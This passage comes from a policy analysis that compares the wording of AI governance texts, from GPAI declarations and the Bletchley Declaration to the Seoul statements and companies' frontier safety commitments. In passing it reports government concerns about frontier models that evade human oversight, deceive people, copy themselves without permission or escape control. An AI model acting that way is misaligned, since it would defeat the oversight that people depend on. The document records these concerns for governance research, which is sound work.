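The additions on opportunity are longer and more concrete. Ministers wrote about growth, innovation, and fair access to computing power, datasets and software. They made sustainable agriculture a new priority.

The choice of verbs slightly favours opportunity. Ministers only "acknowledge" the need to deal with risks, but they "support" India's plan to widen access to computing and "embrace" AI in agriculture. In their firmest wording on safety, they affirm a commitment "to continue to work within our respective jurisdictions" on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with regulation "as appropriate". This belongs on the second rung of the ladder because ministers promise to continue existing work, and each government decides what that work is. They used "we are committed to" only for GPAI's publicity, standing and membership.

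The new vocabulary probably came from the G7. On 30 October 2023, G7 leaders welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct for "Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems", both negotiated in the Hiroshima AI Process (ITU Association of Japan, *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center*, 2025). In the same statement, the leaders told ministers to finish the wider framework in cooperation with GPAI and the OECD (G7, 2023). Japan held the G7 presidency that year and was also GPAI's lead chair.

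Bletchley is a less likely source. GPAI's ministers mentioned it mainly to acknowledge GPAI's own contribution to it. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) says the risks of "frontier" AI set the Bletchley Declaration apart, and the ministers did not use the word "frontier" in any of their four texts.

The same paper describes both the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration as direct responses to recent advances in generative and general-purpose AI. ChatGPT and its successors may therefore have changed GPAI's language indirectly, through wording that diplomats had already agreed elsewhere. The jump in the table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because GPAI's ministers could repeat what the G7 had just endorsed without making a new judgement about AI.

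India's influence is easier to trace than the origin of the list of risks. The ministers' declaration in Tokyo included a clause supporting Japan's intention, and the one in New Delhi included a clause supporting India's. The theme changed from resilience to access because the chair changed.

### New Delhi against Bletchley

Early readers compared the December text with the Bletchley Declaration, issued six weeks earlier. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, found the later text more "pro-innovation" and thought its balanced tone implied that some compromises on safety might be necessary. An Indian Express article had already contrasted the two. According to Vajiram & Ravi's summary of the article, *The GPAI New Delhi declaration attempts to find a balance*, governments at Bletchley put safety and security risks at the centre, while in New Delhi they treated AI as inherently good, with some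 harms to mitigate.

*New Delhi's quest for AI collaboration* (Gateway House, 2023), written before the declaration was public, also uses the word "balance", in a quotation from an unnamed expert. The quoted words match the Indian Express summary exactly, and Deepak P. cites the Indian Express article for the same point. The apparent agreement among the three commentators may therefore come from one journalist's reading, which the other two repeated.

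That reading is mostly right. Ten clauses of the December text concern opportunity and four concern safety, and ministers did not mention catastrophic harm. Deepak P. also noticed that "safe" comes first in "safe, secure, and trustworthy", though ministers had listed other adjectives in the paragraph before it. The wording does not fully support the suggestion of a compromise on safety, because ministers wanted to maximise benefits and mitigate risks but did not say which should take priority if the two conflict.

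The summary of the Indian Express article says the declaration supports AI in agriculture and healthcare, but the declaration does not mention healthcare. India's minister of state for IT, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, had mentioned it at a briefing, according to Rediff's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023). Chandrasekhar also presented the declaration chiefly as a promise to put GPAI at the front of AI innovation. Commentators whose only source was the briefing were reporting what the host had emphasized.

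The New Delhi declaration is more optimistic than the Bletchley Declaration but, unlike GPAI's earlier Tokyo declaration, it discusses risk. The United States, the United Kingdom and India endorsed both the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, so the difference between the two cannot be explained only by some countries being more cautious than others. The United Kingdom had called the Bletchley meeting to discuss frontier risks, whereas GPAI existed to run applied projects, and governments may have been content to say different things in each setting.

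### July 2024: more risks, weaker evidence of concern

India hosted again in July 2024, this time as lead chair. The declaration by GPAI (2024) mainly announces the merger, and 12 of its 19 numbered paragraphs are about how the partnership would work, but it also has the longest list of risks in the series. Ministers acknowledged risks "related to safety and security and potential malicious uses", particularly from advanced AI systems. They expanded the earlier list to include discriminatory bias, children's wellbeing, the environment, unfair competition and widening digital divides.

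India, the host, was concerned about malicious use earlier than the declarations suggest. At the December 2023 summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned that AI could become a weapon in the hands of terrorists, Gateway House reported. The declaration adopted there does not mention the subject. Either India did not press for its inclusion or other members did not want it, and it is impossible to tell which without the drafts.

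The July text has the highest safety score in the table, but four of its five safety clauses count only because they contain the stock phrase. Ministers used the phrase when they described the opportunities of AI, the OECD's support, their invitation to new members and the partnership's international role. Without it, the July text would have one safety clause, the same number as the Tokyo text. That clause lists many harms, though, so the two texts are not equally cautious. The count doesn't show this difference because it gives a full paragraph on risk the same weight as a passing adjective.

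Ministers plainly "commit" only to retaining GPAI's open structure and merging its groups of experts. On opportunity, they recognise AI's potential for sustainable development and call on other countries to help harness it. They do not repeat the specific promises of December 2023 about computing power and agriculture.

### Belgrade and the enlarged membership

Serbia hosted the first ministerial council after the merger, and the resulting declaration is dated 4 December (GPAI, 2024). Its purpose is to settle the merged partnership's identity and set out its future work. The declaration again describes risks in general terms. Ministers considered "mitigating the risks" to be of critical interest and listed risk identification as a research topic alongside employment, agriculture and biotechnology. They did not mention advanced AI systems or malicious use, and only took note of international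 discussions about the rapid pace of AI development.

They did use their strongest verb for safety, "committing" in the preamble to promote the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. However, the commitment was to build on the OECD principles and GPAI's earlier work. The opportunities are equally broad: sustainable development, help with the world's most pressing challenges, and narrower divides between countries.

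The council's record (GPAI, 2024) shows unusually clearly how little ministers can change at the meeting itself. The chair reported one edit since the drafting sessions, the removal of "we" from the start of each sentence. Someone then suggested adding a reference to UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. The ministers had reaffirmed their commitment to that recommendation in July, but the enlarged membership was "not fully aligned" on mentioning it, and the chair kept to the negotiated draft.

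GPAI's 2022 terms allowed a two-thirds vote when members disagreed. In Belgrade the chair looked for consensus among 44 members. That could also explain the vaguer language on risk, although the record contains no mention of a dispute about it.

The adoption was also not completed at the meeting. One delegation asked for more time for internal approvals, and EU governments approved the text only on 19 December, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024).

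### No declaration since

In the Belgrade text, ministers committed to meet again in Bratislava. In May 2025 Slovakia told other EU governments that the summit would take place that November and that officials would draft a "Bratislava Declaration". The plan, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025), included sessions on computing power, energy, investment, agriculture, and safe and secure AI.

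An AI forum did take place in Bratislava that month. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, lists the forum's three main events as a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on education and skills. If GPAI's ministerial council also met there, it issued no declaration. The latest declaration listed in the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* is from Belgrade.

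The council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI summit, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs. The co-chairs issued a summary statement, which other members did not have to endorse, instead of a declaration. GPAI (2026) welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as members and listed planned work on computing capacity, AI agents, a policy toolkit and agriculture. The statement retains the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" but does not include the word "risk".

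## The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, November 2023

In November 2023, the British government hosted a summit on the dangers of frontier AI at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Many of the same governments attended GPAI's ministerial meeting in New Delhi six weeks later, in December, which covered a broader subject.

### Why the UK called it and what it left out

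Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, decided in the summer of 2023 to hold the summit. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for it, explained the timing to MPs a week after it ended, in evidence published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, and said neither governments nor the developers could predict what they would be able to do. By this account, the UK was responding to existing models and preparing for future ones.

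The UK government also had an economic motive. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, promised not to "rush to regulate" and argued that leading the world in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. When the government announced the summit's five objectives on 4 September, it cited up to $7 trillion in growth over ten years. Four objectives were about understanding and reducing risk, and the last was to showcase how safe AI could be used for good.

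The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms of any kind, including economic ones, but limits the summit's main focus to misuse, such as an attacker using AI to plan a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It describes misinformation, bias and mass automation as "best addressed by the existing international processes", and mentions work under way at the OECD, GPAI and the Council of Europe and in the G7's Hiroshima process.

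The UK was a member of GPAI and could leave subjects to it while still considering them important. Military AI also had its own summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea had started that February. According to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, military use came up but was not a main subject on either day.

### Coding the first day

By 16 October, when it published the programme, the government had added a roundtable on AI's effects on society, including bias and election disruption. The programme, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists eight roundtables for the first day, between an opening plenary and a closing panel. Four were about risks, one each on misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control and effects on society. The other four were about what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should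 do.

| Session | Chair | Codes | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening plenary | None listed | None | Remarks by governments |
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | Safety, security | Risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity |
| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Safety | Risks from sudden leaps in capability |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Safety | Loss of human oversight |
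| Effects on society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford | Safety | Election disruption, bias, crime |
| Developers | Michelle Donelan, British minister | Safety | Risk thresholds and safeguards |
| National policymakers | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Safety, opportunity | Managing risks; "opportunities" in the title only |
| International community | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Safety, opportunity | Managing risks, realising opportunities |
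| Scientists | Angela McLean, UK chief scientific adviser | Safety, opportunity | Technical safety; "opportunities" in the title only |
| AI for the next generation (panel) | None listed | Opportunity | AI in education |

Of the ten sessions at Bletchley, eight (80%) count as safety, four (40%) as opportunity and one (10%) as security. At AI for Good in 2017, the shares were 29% for safety and 71% for opportunity. Two of the Bletchley sessions count as opportunity only because of their titles. A stricter coder would not count them, which would widen the contrast with 2017.

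On the second day, ministers held three more roundtables that the October programme had not listed. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises these discussions. One was entirely about useful applications, from detecting fraud to improving food supply chains, and another was largely about disinformation and deepfakes in elections. An analysis that coded only the published programme would miss both and make the summit look slightly narrower in focus than it was.

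### Inside the roundtables

The organisers kept the press out of the roundtables, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*. The main record is a set of short summaries, which the UK government discussed with each chair and then published in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The summaries do not identify who said what.

The group on loss of control thought that current models did not threaten humanity's survival and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human control. But its members saw too little evidence to rule the danger out, so they suggested possible government restrictions on some frontier development, or "potentially even a pause". Yi Zeng's group warned that developers cannot withdraw an openly released model if it turns out to be dangerous.

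The group on misuse judged that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for unskilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. Scientists asked for off switches that nobody could remove, similar to the "kill switch" an engineer had mentioned in Geneva six years earlier. In the group on society, participants described existing AI as an "existential" threat to democracy, human rights and equality.

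Each roundtable opened with a presentation by the government's AI researchers. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about one presentation in which a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. So bias was on the agenda in practice, although the scope paper had left it to other bodies.

Some participants wanted to go much further than governments did. The *Chair's Summary* records suggestions that governments should sometimes presume a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, and should test models during training. Several people also thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. No government endorsed these ideas in the texts issued at the summit, so they are evidence only of what participants discussed.

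### Who was on the list

The official list of attendees, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 120 entries besides the host:

- 46 are under academia and civil society, of which 17 are universities or parts of universities.
- 40 are companies and related organisations, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately.
- 27 are governments.
- Seven are international bodies, including the UN, the OECD, ITU and GPAI.

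The entries are organisations rather than people, so the list doesn't show how many seats each one had. The government's categories are also loose. "Academia and civil society" includes the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public body that Clifford chaired, and the industry list includes a few non-profits. Roughly a third of the entries are companies, so the claim that the summit was "dominated by Big Tech" is hard to support from the list alone, though a large developer may have had far more influence than a small university.

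Governments were much more prominent at Bletchley than at the first AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2017, where only four of about 120 speakers had a government or parliamentary role. The comparison is rough because the Geneva list is of speakers and the Bletchley list is of organisations. Even so, the greater government presence helps explain why Bletchley, unlike Geneva, could produce a declaration.

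### The dispute over China

The invitation to China divided Sunak's party. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding a leading AI nation, HuffPost UK reported. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, had told the Daily Mail the week before that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, called on him to withdraw the invitation, saying that China used AI for state control and could not be expected to keep an agreement, according to The Independent.

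China attended the summit and endorsed the declaration. Its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke in the opening plenary, and the delegation called for developing countries to have more say in AI governance (Xinhua, *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, 2023). The list of attendees also included Alibaba and Tencent.

It was at first unclear whether China had taken part in the second day. Britain did not list China among that day's "like-minded" participants and declined to explain why. China's science ministry said the next day that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting, The Japan Times (2023) reported. Clifford later told MPs that there had been two meetings, one chaired by Donelan for ministers from every country present, including China, and one chaired by Sunak on safety testing for countries with close security ties. He said there had been no disagreement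 with China, because the organisers had decided early on not to include it in the testing talks. He said they did so because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets and the tests would be intrusive.

China's absence from the testing statement is therefore no sign that it rejected the idea, since nobody had asked it to sign.

China's presence affected the declaration. Clifford conceded that the text had to stay "relatively high-level", but thought China's participation justified this. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later called the invitation politically challenging but correct, though it was not a detached observer, since its president had chaired a roundtable. Truss questioned whether China would comply, but a declaration this general requires little of its signatories.

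### Workers and rights groups

On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that focused on remote risks while people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms. They also objected that the companies building frontier AI were helping to shape the rules for it. Amnesty International (2023) complained that the agenda favoured the technology industry and neglected people already suffering harm.

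Clifford had attributed the small guest list to the size of the venue and the wish for a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). About 150 people eventually took part. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the organisers also pointed to 24 earlier consultation events where people had raised subjects including deepfakes, discrimination, job losses and autonomous weapons.

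After the summit, Emran Mian, a senior official in Donelan's department, told MPs that the split between groups worried about present harms and companies worried about existential ones was "massively oversold". Mian noted that the government had published the names of the civil society organisations that attended, and said they did not all care about the same kind of risk.

The organisers had a reasonable case that they had included rights groups. The attendee list includes the Algorithmic Justice League, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the African Commission on Human and People's Rights. It also includes Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which had signed the open letter, so some of the critics had been invited.

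The unions had the better argument, because the list includes no trade union and the programme does not mention jobs. Consultation could do little to change this, since two of the four main partner events took place after the government had published the programme.

### What governments endorsed

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" for wellbeing, peace and prosperity. The governments mention health, education, food security, clean energy and the SDGs in the first two paragraphs, before they turn to risks.

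The Bletchley Declaration discusses AI's risks in daily life before turning to frontier AI. It says that human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and data protection all need attention, as does AI's ability to produce deceptive content. It calls these issues "critically important" and affirms the urgency of dealing with them.

The Bletchley Declaration identified two sources of danger from frontier AI: deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what people want. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also about disinformation. They wrote that there was "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, but did not estimate how likely it was.

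Brief accounts tend to mention catastrophic harm and omit the rest of the declaration. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), for example, described it as an agreement to help prevent such harm from the most powerful models. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* was more complete and included help for developing countries among the declaration's five main principles.

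The omission is understandable, because the verbs are stronger where governments dealt with the frontier.

| Subject | Verb | What governments put their names to |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks in general | Resolve | Working together through existing forums |
| Frontier risks | Resolve; "will focus on" | Closer cooperation, shared evidence, national policies based on risk |
| Frontier safety research | Resolve | Support for an international research network |
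| Global dialogue | Resolve | Keeping it going, and continuing safety research |
| Developers' safety tests | Affirm; encourage | Developers bear a strong responsibility and should be open about their plans |
| Bias, privacy, human rights | Welcome; affirm | These issues need attention |
| Developing countries | Welcome | Policies that help them build AI capacity |
| Regulation that favours innovation | Recognise | Countries should consider it |

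Even the strongest commitments in the Bletchley Declaration are mostly to cooperate, study and continue discussions. The agenda item on national policies came closest to promising domestic action, but the governments added that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances".

Coded by the same rules as the GPAI texts, the Bletchley declaration has 22 clauses, of which 16 concern safety, eight opportunity and one security. GPAI's December 2023 declaration has 23 clauses, with four on safety, ten on opportunity and three on security. Two of Bletchley's safety clauses count as such only because they use the general word "safe", and removing them would hardly change the comparison. Bletchley's opportunity count is less certain because it includes clauses in which governments cite AI's benefits only as a reason for doing something else. A strict coder could cut it to five or six.

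### Testing, the science report and the institutes

Different groups backed the other results of the summit.

| Output | Who backed it |
|---|---|
| Safety testing statement | Ten countries, the EU and nine AI companies |
| "State of the Science" report | 29 countries and the EU |
| UK AI Safety Institute | The British government |
| US AI Safety Institute | The American government |
| AI for Development, £80 million for work in Africa | The UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others |

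The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore as the countries at Sunak's meeting. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. All of them acknowledged that frontier models should be tested for dangerous capabilities before and after release. Governments said they "plan" to invest in this testing, depending on their circumstances.

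Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed in the statement to give governments access for testing before release, but the published text contains no such promise. The companies may well have made it at the summit or in separate agreements, and three leading developers had already promised the UK access that summer. A coder should still score the statement as written. Clifford also acknowledged that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

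The testing statement refers repeatedly to "national security", a phrase that does not appear in the declaration. The difference is probably due to the testing statement's narrower subject and smaller group of signatories. Allies could discuss national security with one another more easily than with China. A change of host or a new model cannot explain the difference, because the two texts had the same host and came out a day apart.

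The science report had wider support. Sunak had proposed it on 26 October, taking the UN's climate panel as the model, and a week later the countries at the summit agreed to support it. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. Yoshua Bengio would chair the report, the UK would provide the secretariat, and countries would nominate experts to an advisory panel. The report would summarise existing research on frontier AI without recommending policies, which probably made it easier for governments that disagreed about regulation to take part. Mexico, which did not sign the declaration, also backed the report. The project became the International AI Safety Report.

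Aaron Bell, an MP on the committee, worried that a report needing agreement among 28 countries would be immediately out of date. Clifford replied that this was why the next summit would be in six months rather than twelve, with the report due before it.

Sunak had announced the UK AI Safety Institute in the same speech, and the government launched it on 2 November. It grew out of a taskforce set up earlier that year to test frontier models. Mian told MPs that it had £100 million for that financial year and the next, with the same level of funding promised until the end of the decade. Its remit covered risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control. Axios reported that Kamala Harris, then the US Vice President, said the American institute would apply the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. By October 2024, the Carnegie Endowment was calling the British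 institute the blueprint for a growing network of others.

South Korea and France agreed to host the next two summits. When Bell asked whether those would also be about safety, Clifford replied, "It will be for the hosts." Both countries, however, had accepted on the understanding that they would hold an AI safety summit. According to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), British policy also took a "sharp turn" later.

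## The two Seoul summits of 2024, civil and military

South Korea hosted both 2024 summits in Seoul with British help, but their agendas hardly overlapped. The May summit continued the series begun at Bletchley Park, and the September summit belonged to a separate series on military AI.

### The May summit

Leaders met by video for 90 minutes on the evening of 21 May, and ministers met in person for just over three hours the next afternoon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. Yoon Suk Yeol, then South Korea's president, and Rishi Sunak chaired the leaders' session. It brought together the G7 countries, Singapore, Australia and the heads of the UN, the EU and the OECD, as Asia News Network's *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable* reported. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit day 1 and 2 programme* announced a wider ministers' session,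 with 30 countries and people from companies, universities and civil society.

Seoul's two sessions are too few to code as an agenda. Recoding one debatable session changed a category's share by ten percentage points at Bletchley and would change it by 50 in Seoul. The comparison therefore has to be based on the texts.

South Korea's foreign ministry also ran an all-day AI Global Forum at the same site on 22 May, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. The Korea Times (2024) reported that companies made a pledge at the forum, separate from the safety commitments that the two governments had announced the day before.

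### Who wanted more than safety

The Seoul summit's three official goals were safety, innovation and inclusivity. Innovation meant developing and adopting AI, and inclusivity meant sharing its benefits within and between countries, so both count as opportunity in the coding.

The evidence suggests that South Korea asked for the two additions. Yoon joined the Bletchley summit by video and called for fair opportunities to compete and innovate, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Presents AI and Digital Directions to World Leaders*. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opening Remarks* at the AI Global Forum trace the forum to a speech on digital ethics and AI governance that Yoon gave in Paris in June 2023, before the Bletchley summit and before South Korea was chosen as the next host.

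In the days before the Seoul summit, Wang Yun-jong of the presidential National Security Office told reporters that the agenda now included "innovation and inclusivity", Michigan Public (2024) reported. A science ministry official said that South Korea would present the three goals of safety, innovation and inclusivity to the world, "expanding beyond AI safety alone". In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) described this wider scope as the purpose of the meeting. Afterwards, the presidential office said the summit was significant because it moved from one principle to three, according to The Asia Business Daily.

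South Korean officials had an obvious interest in claiming credit for broadening the discussion, but the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada also thought that South Korea had broadened it. There is no sign that Britain objected. On the eve of the summit, Sunak and Yoon presented all three principles together in a joint newspaper article, with innovation first (The Asia Business Daily's *Joint Op-Ed Ahead of AI Seoul Summit*).

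The two governments described the results differently. The UK government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, opens with severe risks and safety testing and puts innovation and inclusivity last among its main points. The South Korean presidential office began with the expansion of the agenda beyond safety.

### The leaders' declaration, its annex and the ministers' statement

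Governments issued three texts, all of which appear in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024).

| Text | Who signed | Approximate length | Subject | Specific dangers from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | 700 words | Safety, innovation, inclusivity and international cooperation | None |
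| Statement of Intent (annex) | The same leaders | 400 words | The science of AI safety | None |
| Ministerial Statement | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | 1,700 words | The three goals in turn | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight |

The leaders' declaration is less than half as long as the ministers' statement and much more general. In nine paragraphs, leaders touched on human rights, creativity, gender diversity, the environment, the Sustainable Development Goals and the work of half a dozen international bodies. The annex is even shorter but keeps to one subject, so brevity alone does not explain why the declaration is so general.

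Under the coding rules used for Bletchley, the Seoul leaders' declaration has 21 clauses, of which 11 concern safety, eight opportunity and two security. The Bletchley declaration had 16 safety clauses out of 22. Five of Seoul's 11 count as safety clauses only because they repeat the formula "safety, innovation and inclusivity" or its adjectives. Wang had expected the leaders' session to concentrate on AI's risks and side effects. It may have done so, but the leaders did not specify in any of the 21 clauses what harm they wanted to prevent.

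The only argument for linking the goals is in the annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In it, leaders affirmed that safety is "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation". The rest of the annex is about how to study safety. Leaders expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network for safety science and listed steps that this "may include", such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building tests together. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, treats the network of AI safety institutes as one of the summit's main results.

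The ministers were far more specific, recognising two ways a frontier model could pose severe risks. It might give "non-state actors" meaningful help in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. At Bletchley, governments had written of "catastrophic" harm and problems of control without explaining how a model might escape control. The Seoul ministers dropped the word "catastrophic" and did not name cyberattacks, which had been a particular concern at Bletchley.

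They also arranged their statement under the three goals. Safety has six paragraphs and a little over half of the words, while innovation has four paragraphs and inclusivity has three.

Most of the text by word count is about safety, but most of its promises are about opportunity. Ministers wrote that they "are committed" four times, always under innovation or inclusivity. These commitments were to a good environment for innovation, better access to AI resources for researchers, AI education, and advances in the technology, though promises to "support" an environment do not bind anyone to much. Under safety, ministers recognised, acknowledged, encouraged, planned and aimed. Their firmest verb on risk is "resolve", near the end, and it covers only joint work on future scientific reports.

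The British press release announced that 27 nations "commit" to work together on severe risks. In the statement, ministers "plan to collaborate" on identifying the thresholds at which risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit in France.

China was not at the leaders' session, so its absence from the leaders' declaration does not show that it refused to sign. The ministers' statement is the better comparison with Bletchley. Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but are not on the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand are on the list but had not endorsed Bletchley at the time. *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that China did not rule out taking part in future. Freshfields describes the signatories as generally Western-allied democracies, which is true of the leaders' texts but less true of the ministers'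 list, which includes Saudi Arabia, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates.

### What the companies promised

On 21 May the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China, whose government did not sign anything in Seoul.

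AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, has the full text. The companies promised to work as follows:

1. Assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessments should also consider tests by outside evaluators and governments, again as appropriate.
2. Set thresholds, meaning the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduces it. Explain the choice, give examples and monitor how close each model comes.
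3. State how the company will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
4. Continue developing and deploying a model only if the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", if nothing can achieve that, do not develop or deploy it at all.
5. Publish all this in a safety framework before the summit in France, and then report on progress. Companies may hold back details that would increase risk, or that are too commercially sensitive to justify disclosure, but should still share them with trusted parties such as their home governments.

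Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. One of its thresholds is a model that could significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached this threshold, so it released the model with stronger protection against theft and against attempts to get round its safeguards (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

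In the fourth step, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy" a model, which is firmer than anything governments signed that week. The leaders only "note" the commitments. However, each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly explain why.

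### How many kept the promise to publish

The deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025. The Midas Project reported later that month that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their commitments (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025)).

Four more companies have signed since the summit, which makes 20. The latest full count is from December 2025, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the following:

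| What they had published by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower (2) | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

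Zhang and colleagues count all eight companies in the lower two rows as having broken the commitment. The eight include the only three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. In December 2024, however, seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of safety commitments and pledged to assess models before releasing them.

The deadline may have had some effect. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced over half of the frameworks that year.

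A company's published framework may not contain everything it agreed to in Seoul. Of the 12 policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, it cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that one company gains little by stopping while others continue.

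*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 documents on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The paper found that the documents often qualify important decisions, including whether to pause, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Several companies also judge their own risks relative to their competitors' risks, so standards could fall everywhere at once.

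The criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and many go beyond what companies accepted in Seoul, so these low scores do not measure how far companies broke their Seoul commitments. A more useful figure is 51%, the score a hypothetical company would get by matching the best of its peers on every criterion. Most companies could evidently promise much more than they do by adopting practices their peers already use.

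Legislators have since made parts of the promise compulsory. California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework since 1 January 2026, and New York will do so from 2027. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice that calls for similar frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but judges that they still have "weak teeth".

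This makes the Seoul commitments hard to assess on their own. Companies may have improved their frameworks in 2026 mainly because of the new laws, but Zhang and colleagues think the voluntary frameworks influenced those laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the frameworks' effectiveness in reducing risk uncertain, partly because no standard external audit exists.

### Military AI: The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

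The military series, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague in February 2023. Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons* lists the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain as co-hosts of the September 2024 summit in Seoul. The military summit was much larger than the civil summit in May. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reports 1,952 attendees from 96 countries, including 38 officials of ministerial rank.

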